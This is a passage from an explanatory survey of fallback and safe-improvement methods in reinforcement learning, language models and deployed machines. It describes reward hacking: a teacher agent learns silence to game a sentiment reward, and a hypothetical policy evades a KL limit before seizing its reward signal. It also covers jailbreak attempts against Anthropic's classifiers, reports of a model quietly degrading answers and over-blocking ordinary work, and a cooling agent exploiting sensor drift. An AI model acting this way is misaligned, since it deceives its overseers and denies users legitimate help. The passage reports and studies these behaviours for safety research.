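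$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $\delta'$ is a further allowance for error. Changing the threshold does not reduce this term. On the 25-state grid, getting it down to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs.

Simão and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated helicopter that scores more points for landing close to a target. For each dataset size, they trained each method on 1,000 datasets. The baseline averaged 2.27 points. In the rows marked "estimated", a neural network learned to imitate the baseline from the data.

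| Method | Beat baseline (3,000 steps) | Average (3,000) | Beat baseline (10,000 steps) | Average (10,000) | 1st percentile (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
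| Double-DQN (ordinary learning) | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 steps, RaMDP had a higher average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but its bad runs were far worse. Soft-SPIBB did best throughout, which is good evidence for it despite the doubts about its theory. However, the researchers tuned the settings by running trained policies in the simulator, which a real offline learner can't do. They report that performance was stable over a wide range of settings.

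### Testing the whole policy

Another approach is to train a new policy by any method and deploy it only if it passes a statistical test. If it fails, the old policy stays in use, so the fallback replaces the whole new policy rather than single actions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed this as *high-confidence policy improvement* in 2015.

As Laroche and colleagues describe it, the program trains candidates on one part of the data and uses importance sampling to test them on the rest. For $n$ test runs with an average re-weighted return of $\bar X$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, one version of the test uses the lower bound

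$$\bar X - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\, t_{1-\delta,\,n-1},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the old policy earns 10 points a run, and 100 test runs give the new one an average of 10.8 with a standard deviation of 6. At 95% confidence $t$ is 1.66, so the lower bound is $10.8 - 1.66 \times 0.6 = 9.8$, and the old policy stays. If 400 runs gave the same average and spread, the bound would be 10.3 and the new policy would replace it.

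This test needs no model and doesn't require a finite number of states, but it works badly for long tasks. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions at random and the new policy always picks one of them. After 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million matches the new policy at every step, and every other run has a weight of zero. Simão and colleagues add that the t-test assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which is wrong when there are few runs.

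The version in Laroche and colleagues' experiments was also weaker than the name suggests. It compared mixtures of the trained policy and the baseline in steps of 10%, and picked the one with the highest lower bound. Testing ten new candidates on the same data, each with a nominal 5% chance of a wrong bound, could raise the chance of at least one wrong bound to as much as 50%. The setting that worked best had a confidence of only 10%, at which the formula's "lower bound" is above the measured average. The method was nearly safe on the grid, but the test can explain little of that safety at this setting.

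*Seldonian algorithms*, which Thomas and colleagues described in a 2017 preprint and published in *Science* in 2019, apply the same idea to requirements other than reward. The user defines a measure $g$ that is above zero when behaviour is unacceptable, such as a rate of dangerously low blood glucose above a stated limit. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\left[g(\text{returned solution}) \le 0\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

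The algorithm picks a candidate policy using one part of the data and tests it on the other. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and a system with an existing policy can keep using that policy. High-confidence policy improvement is the case in which $g$ is the old policy's value minus the new one's. The guarantee covers only the requirements the user wrote down, and the old policy may also fail to meet them.

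### When the baseline itself is unsafe

SPIBB has that weakness too. If the second action in the worked example is driving along the edge of the dock, the new policy still does it 30% of the time. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) therefore compute a shield from the same data. Designers must supply the unsafe set, the target states and a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

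For each possible transition, the program calculates a range that should contain its true probability. It then finds the worst-case chance that the system will fail to reach a target safely after a given action, if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield removes actions for which this chance is above a limit $\theta$. It also removes them from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the remaining actions. SPIBB then improves this corrected baseline.

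The ranges narrow slowly. In a problem with 800 possible transitions and 90% confidence overall, the margin is 22 percentage points either way after 100 observations of an action, and 2.2 points after 10,000. The limit also applies to each action separately, without counting earlier risks, so small risks can add up over a run.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four problems, with 1,000 repetitions each. It helped most with small datasets. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, the shielded policies avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal when data were scarce. In a version of Pacman with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

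The Pacman limit was 1%, and reducing the margin for one action to that level would take tens of thousands of observations of that action. When no action meets the limit, the program allows those that come closest, without a guarantee. The shield probably used this rule often in Pacman, so the result supports ranking actions by estimated danger more than it supports the theorem.

### Larger problems and continuous states

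The factor $2^{|S|}$ in the original theorem makes the required count grow in proportion to the number of states. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, quote a later bound without it. Correcting an apparent misprint and ignoring the predicted improvement, the required threshold is

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

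On the 25-state grid, this lowers the threshold for a loss of 0.1 from 33 million to 18 million. With 1,000 states, the reduction is more than thirtyfold. A tighter formula for the permitted loss reduces the grid's error term from 181 to 73 at a threshold of 10, which is still far more than any policy there could lose.

Their own method combines counts to use the data more efficiently. If a floor is equally slippery everywhere, two observations on each of 100 squares count as 200 observations of the same slip. This cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid and on a game of rock-paper-scissors. But one wrong estimate now affects many states at once. Some of the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB, and raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect.

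Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that cannot be optimal whatever the unknown probabilities are. If the worst possible result of one action is better than the best possible result of another, they can reject the second without any data. This also reduced the amount of data needed about a hundredfold in some problems. A more exact version of the check took six hours to examine one action in one state, so they judge it impractical for now.

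These counts assume that the same state comes up repeatedly, but a helicopter is almost never in exactly the same position at the same speed twice. Laroche and colleagues therefore use a *pseudo-count*, in which each recorded step with the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. Three such steps at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 give a pseudo-count of 1.3. The helicopter results in the table used this method with thresholds of 3 for the larger datasets and 1 for the smaller ones. The theorems assume a finite number of states and exact counts, so they don't cover this method.

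The helicopter's state has only four variables. Dividing each into ten ranges gives 10,000 cells, but the same division for a quadrotor with 12 variables gives a trillion. Almost every state would be far from any recorded one, and SPIBB would copy the baseline nearly everywhere. With camera images, the distance between two sets of pixels may be a poor guide to whether the same action is safe in both. Laroche and colleagues suggest using pseudo-counts from neural networks for larger tasks. Simão and colleagues warn that researchers developed such methods to encourage exploration, and that the methods have not proved reliable enough for deciding when to be cautious.

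## Language models: a frozen reference policy and a fallback model

A language model almost never receives the same text twice, so developers can't count how often each reply appears in the data the way SPIBB counts actions. They can still use an earlier version of the model as a reference. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network learns to predict which one they prefer. Its score becomes the reward. Training raises this reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its *reference policy*, a frozen copy from before the training began.

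### A price on departing from the reference

If $x$ is a complete reply, $r(x)$ its reward and $\pi_0$ the reference policy, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

The second term contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often writes replies that the reference would hardly ever write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is

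$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain reply once in a million times, and that reply has a reward of 10 while all others have a reward of 0. At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the reply's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the best policy writes it 2.2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time. A policy that always wrote this reply would have a divergence of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ from the reference. The penalty for that divergence is 13.8 at $\beta = 1$, which exceeds the reward of 10, but 6.9 at $\beta = 0.5$.

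Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ that works for one reward function may be too small for another with larger rewards. The penalty only pulls the policy towards the reference. No rule checks a reply before the model sends it or switches control to the reference. The formula limits how much any probability can rise (by a factor of 22,000 in the first case), but an increase that size can turn a small risk into a large one, and the limit holds only for a policy that solves the training problem exactly.

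Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty for a reason other than safety, which is that without it the best policy would write only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where trained models became repetitive and less fluent. With the penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior that training moves the model towards. On this view, $\beta$ expresses how strongly the developers trust the reward as evidence.

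The same view allows stricter targets. To rule out swearing, developers could set the probability of every text that contains a curse to zero and keep the relative probabilities of the others the same. The simplest way to sample from that target is to generate a text, discard it if it contains a curse, and try again, which amounts to a shield.

Korbak and colleagues concede that models can exploit errors in the reward and that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. The result of a Bayesian update also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the 10 points in the example were an error in the reward network's output, the update would amplify the error.

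### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. Practice may have changed since then. They object to using the predictive model as the reference because developers trust the behaviour of certain people, and the model has only learned to predict those people from examples.

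Staying close to a model that imitates a trusted teacher doesn't guarantee staying close to the teacher. Suppose the teacher never insults a student, but the imitator would do so 1% of the time. Ordinary training measures the imitator's error on what the teacher does, so this flaw adds only 0.01 to its divergence. A new policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the teacher, measured on what the new policy does, is infinite because it sometimes does something she never does.

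An imitator can't avoid such errors in unfamiliar situations, where it lacks the evidence to rule actions out. Cohen and colleagues work out how much room for error this leaves. They use an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program.

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves.
2. Construct a second one that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues as much reward as possible.
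3. Both hypotheses have predicted the data so far equally well, so the data can't favour either of them.
4. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer than the first, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight.

The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to pursuing reward after the event. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward has a divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats. If the extra code took 200 bits, the limit would be about 139 nats, however long the run continued afterwards. Over a million actions, that would average at most about 0.00014 nats per action.

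Simple events and simple goals need little code, so they leave the most room. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the limit more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. They consider the result dangerous because they expect an agent with near-maximal reward to have done something harmful to get it, such as taking control of the reward signal.

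#### The silent teacher

Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward.

A fixed penalty did not work because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. The researchers therefore designed a network that cannot exceed a set limit on divergence over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained four agents with a limit of 10 and three with a limit of 20, and discarded one that had learned too little.

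The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. Once the transcript contained a run of empty turns, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more of them, so each further silence used very little of the budget. With the larger budget, the agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns.

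A divergence budget of 10 is enough to turn a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent throughout even one conversation in 22,000, so Mixtral's estimate of how often this happens was probably too high. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model above the 10-budget agents 85% of the time and above the 20-budget agents 89% of the time. With the same total budget, longer conversations contained at least as high a proportion of silences but had a lower divergence per token, so developers who monitor only the average per token could miss such a change.

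Silence is a mild failure, and a quirk in the scoring rewarded it here. The experiment supports the claim that a model can switch to a simple, unnatural behaviour while diverging little from the reference policy, even under a strict limit on divergence that ordinary training does not impose. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test their claim that high-reward behaviour is usually simple.

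#### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed alternative is a *pessimistic* imitator, which keeps all the hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis gives action A a probability of 70% and action B 30%, while another gives them 90% and 10%. The imitator assigns 70% to A and 10% to B, and in the remaining 20% of cases a person decides what to do.

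If one of the retained hypotheses is correct, no action has a higher probability under the imitator than under the person. The policy's divergence from the person then can't exceed its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator limits both. An action that the person would never take has a probability of zero, and no finite reward can raise that probability.

This reintroduces a fallback policy, namely the person who answers the requests. The proposal relies on an earlier theorem of Cohen's, which shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. Requests therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. For example, a probability that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ would satisfy the theorem and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

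The proposal is untested because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might overlook the same hypothesis.

### Handing a request to a less capable model

Developers can also switch between two models after training. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for misuse. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The older model also answered, with the same notice, when the classifiers suspected *distillation*, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing one.

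The arrangement has a task policy, a switching rule and a fallback. The robot's fallback takes over when the task policy is about to make a mistake, whereas Opus 4.8 takes over when the user might misuse Fable 5's answer, even if that answer would be excellent. Opus 4.8 is suitable as a fallback because it is less capable. Anthropic has not proved Opus 4.8 safe, and its own safeguards may block the request again.

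If the classifiers caught every such request, users could get no more help with a cyberattack than Opus 4.8 would give them. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers detect the tests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits.

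A request that the classifiers miss reaches the full model. Before the launch, Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on every request). The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect in time.

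#### False alarms and later changes

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor estimate for people in the affected fields, because almost every biology question went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers too broad so it could release the model sooner. A fallback makes this more tolerable, because after a false alarm the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

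*Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, a trade-press article, reports that after Anthropic restored access following a suspension, users on Reddit and elsewhere still complained that the filters were blocking ordinary software work. Another early complaint concerned requests about developing frontier language models. According to Silicon Canals, Fable 5 didn't hand these to Opus 4.8, but gave worse results without telling the user. Anthropic's later help pages list these requests among those that visibly switch models.

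*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August the company rewrote its rules for what counts as a dangerous biology request and retrained the classifier on them, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch to the fallback model. The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it does not show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that the classifier still generally catches them.

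Cybersecurity remains difficult. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high fallback rates there, even though the model can help with routine security tasks. The company has also extended the design to its Opus models, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains:

| Flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 switch to | Opus 5.5 switches to | Opus 5 switches to |
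|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with dangerous uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Frontier language-model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |

Opus 5 is thus the fallback for biology, but it has its own fallback for cybersecurity. Anthropic judges each model separately in each field, and considers Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to carry out long research projects that could create serious biological risks.

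#### How control passes between the models

The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger the switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. In Anthropic's apps, the fallback model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may immediately trigger another fallback, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

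Companies that build on Anthropic's programming interface have to request the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a flagged request otherwise ends in a refusal. It also ends in a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded, or if the user tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning, a case for which Anthropic recommends no fallback. Refusing is therefore the most cautious action in this system, and it remains possible when the fallback model is unavailable.

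A classifier may also fire while an answer is appearing on the screen, in which case the fallback model continues from the text the user has already seen. When several agents work together, only the agent whose request was refused switches models, and the others stay on Fable 5 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

### Quitting as the fallback action

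A language-model *agent* can use tools to send email, move money or edit files as well as write replies, and it may take a harmful action even if its user meant well. For example, a user might ask an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note that contains two addresses. The transfer is irreversible, and the simplest cautious action is to stop and ask which address to use.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would quit a task. It ran 12 models through 144 scenarios with innocent instructions that left out something important. Another language model simulated the tools and rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Each agent received ordinary instructions, a note that it was free to quit, or an order to quit if it could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely.

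Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The explicit order raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The responses of individual models to the explicit order varied widely:

| Model | Safety, ordinary instructions | Safety, ordered to quit | Helpfulness, ordinary instructions | Helpfulness, ordered to quit | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
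| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because several open models rarely quit. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points of safety and lost about 0.10 of helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, so the helpfulness score clearly measures something other than finished tasks. The scenarios were also designed to be risky. On everyday work, the same instruction might make an agent quit unnecessarily, which the experiment did not test.

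The instruction to quit takes almost no effort to add, and some models improve enough to justify trying it. But the model that chooses the actions also decides when to stop, with no independent rule for switching. Llama 3.1 8B received the instruction but never quit, and it scored very low on safety.

### When a block strands the task

Designers can add an independent check that blocks dangerous actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested one in which a language model predicts the consequences of each action and the agent must revise any action predicted to cause harm. This resembles Bastani's one-step check, which uses equations of motion for the prediction instead.

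On digital office tasks, the check raised the safety score of all four models tested. GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 64 to 75 out of 100, but its task completion fell from 86 to 77. Gemini-3.7-Flash gained less than three points in safety, and its task completion did not change. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% with Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% with GLM. Token use on the office tasks was 6.3 times as high with the check as without it. Some of the safety gain remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit seems to come from making the agent reconsider.

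Blocking an action can also cause harm. Suppose an agent has to move a passenger to another flight. It cancels the old booking, and a monitor then blocks the new one because it would break the airline's rules. If the agent quits then, the passenger has no flight. Quitting is a safe fallback only when the task can be left as it is, so its recoverable set excludes the state after the old booking is cancelled and before the new one is made.

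He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, respond to this problem by checking a complete plan before the agent touches anything.

1. A language model translates the written policies into formal rules, and people check and correct them. The airline's policy, for example, became 24 rules.
2. For each task, the agent writes a plan with branches for the different results its tools might return. It can reuse smaller plans that have already passed the check.
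3. A program verifier tests whether every tool call is valid, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it obeys the rules. If the plan fails, the agent repairs it, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call again and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent then looks in the plan for another way forward.

In one example, a plan for cancelling a reservation checked that the booking was less than a day old but did not check whether the passenger had already flown. The verifier rejects such a plan before the reservation is changed.

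He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no violations. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, where "success" means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Success, no guardrail | Success, best other guardrail | Success, SOTERIA | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
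| Airline bookings (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail orders (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Long computer tasks (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

The gains on airline and retail tasks are large. On the long tasks, the unguarded agent finished more if violations don't count against it. Conversations cost more under SOTERIA because the agent writes a new plan after each customer message.

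The absence of violations follows almost by definition, since the monitor blocks whatever the rules forbid and the same rules define a violation. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, which suggests that the first set was incomplete even though people had checked it. With GPT-5.4-mini, verified plans without the monitor still led to 12 violations on the airline tasks, because the agent didn't always follow the plans.

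He and colleagues did not run the monitor without the plans, so their results don't show how much the plans help after a block. Other guardrails that block calls without offering a plan did much worse, but they also used different checks. Some tasks can still end halfway. If a tool returns a result that breaks its specification, SOTERIA aborts the run, and if the plan offers no alternative after a block, the agent has to improvise. A valid plan can also end by declining to continue, so the passenger is protected only if the designers wrote a rule requiring her to finish with one booking or the other.

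## Fallbacks in working machines and how they fail

Fighter aircraft have flown with an automatic fallback for more than a decade. The pilot acts as the task policy, and no part of the system learns. Engineers have since paired learned controllers with fallbacks in commercial cooling plants and in a production car.

### An aircraft that recovers itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* calls such crashes the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Hard turns can make a pilot faint, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. The system starts its roll-and-pull manoeuvre just before it would be too late to avoid a crash.

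Air Combat Command describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. With less than four seconds left before impact, the F-16 rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts one more of each. The laboratory also states that ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these collisions. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. A count of saves can't confirm this estimate. That would require comparing crash rates per flight hour before and after the system was installed. But the saves are still strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has little other chance of survival.

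### Cooling plants that return to their old rules

A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools a large building. Normally, fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations set which machines run and at what temperatures. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a learned agent instead of these rules at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic.

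Every five minutes the agent reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the constrained measurements for each candidate action. The agent discards any action that the networks predict will break a constraint, using a wider safety margin where their predictions disagree. It then usually takes the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, and explores 5% of the time.

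The old rules are the fallback, and they regain control in three situations:

- The agent has broken a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.
- It has produced no action, because of a bug or because the constraints contradict each other.
- Someone at either company is uncomfortable with its recommendations and switches it off. An operator must then flip a switch before it can resume.

The first trigger acts only after a violation, whereas the one-step check is supposed to prevent one. Reacting afterwards is tolerable for cooling water, which can be slightly too warm for a while, but would be useless for a car approaching a wall.

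Luo and colleagues tested each site for three months, with the agent and the old rules in control on alternate days. They discarded the first two hours after each hand-over and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building, and it met the constraints about as often as the old rules did. Engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the comparison was demanding. However, the tests took place in mild seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather, when the machines were close to their maximum capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the result as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

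The claim for Google's data centres is larger and less well supported. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months of automatic control. A local control system checks each action again before carrying it out, and the site's ordinary rules take over if the operators leave AI control. The 30% is relative to the plant's earlier performance, so it may include the effects of other changes. The economics survey doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to it.

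Later results are encouraging but few. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports savings of 14–21% and no violations over 2,000 hours in a production data centre. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), an agent that ran a real building for a two-month cooling season controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms.

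Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) are more cautious still in *From Data to Valves*. Their agent for hotels runs in *shadow mode* on 104 cooling units, recommending valve positions while the ordinary controller continues to set them. They claim no savings. A unit can become active after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or if an operator approves it, and it returns to shadow mode if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the two thresholds should prevent rapid switching, but 60% is a very high violation rate to allow before the ordinary controller takes over again. A separate limit on how far the valve may move in one step always applies.

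### A learned driver beside a classical one

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses Nvidia driving software that contains two complete systems. Nvidia says that an end-to-end neural network does the core driving, while a classical system runs in parallel and provides "redundancy and safety guardrails". The software follows the two-policy pattern, but it isn't clearly an example of reinforcement learning, because the network learned from human driving.

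Public descriptions of the switching rule differ. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of two paths, which Nvidia's Sarah Tariq says is usually the network's. A diagram in a data sheet from NVIDIA (2025) shows a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan", with a label nearby for anomalies and uncertainty. In the first description the car always compares two planners' paths, while in the second it uses the fallback only when there is a problem. The fallback plan presumably comes from the classical system, but neither description gives the threshold at which it would take over.

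Euro NCAP, the independent European crash-test programme, named the CLA the best performer of the 49 models it tested in 2025. According to Nvidia, the assessment includes emergency braking, lane-keeping and speed assistance as well as protection in a crash, so the award shows that the whole car performed well in those tests. It doesn't measure how often the classical system overrules the network or how many collisions this prevents, and Nvidia's account of the award gives no figures for either.

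### A sensor that both policies trust

A correct switching rule can still receive false information. In the campus and commercial plants, Luo and colleagues found sensors whose readings were stuck at one value, jumped suddenly, or were in different units from the constraints. If a constraint requires water to stay below 45°F, a reading of 10 from a Celsius sensor will pass, although the water is at 50°F.

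Sensors also drift. At one stage, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared outlet pipe, which is used to check whether the water meets its 45°F limit. The agent learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still satisfy the limit. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements it discovered. If the chiller's sensor was wrong, the change saved energy and the water still met the limit, but if the shared sensor was wrong, the water was really at 47°F. The old rules could have corrected this, but the system would not have switched to them, because it checked for violations with the same faulty sensor.

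A second sensor helps less if the same fault can disable both. Suppose each sensor fails once in 1,000 trips. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million trips. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as dirt or a shared power supply, both fail together about once in 10,000 trips, a hundred times as often.

Software has the same problem. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) cite experience from nuclear plants in *GURU*, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to design the copies differently. They also argue that a learned model's confidence can't serve as the independent check on its decisions, because the confidence estimate shares the model's blind spots. Google's system uses confidence only as a first filter, and the local controller then applies its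 own constraints.

Nvidia's classical system has its own perception software, so it could detect a pedestrian that the network missed. It might not help if the fault is in something both systems use, and RoboHorizon reports that both run on a single chip. Nvidia says the car's design includes different kinds of sensor and redundant hardware. These should reduce the risk, but how much depends on which parts the two systems share.

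### Damage that changes the machine

The states from which the fallback can recover depend on how the machine behaves, which can change. A fighter with a damaged wing may be unable to climb at 5 g, and the recovery would then start too late if it relied on a prediction based on the intact aircraft. Smaller changes are routine in cooling plants, where dirt and mineral deposits gradually make chillers less efficient and cleaning reverses this at once. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent every day partly for this reason.

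Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, redesigned the Simplex architecture for physical damage. RSimplex extends L1Simplex, which Phan and colleagues had planned to draw on, and describes the machine as

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + f_k(x,t),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are the known part of the model. The unknown term $f_k$ covers everything the model omits after the $k$th failure. In their example of a pendulum on a cart, a damaged wheel increases friction, and $f_k$ contains the extra drag.

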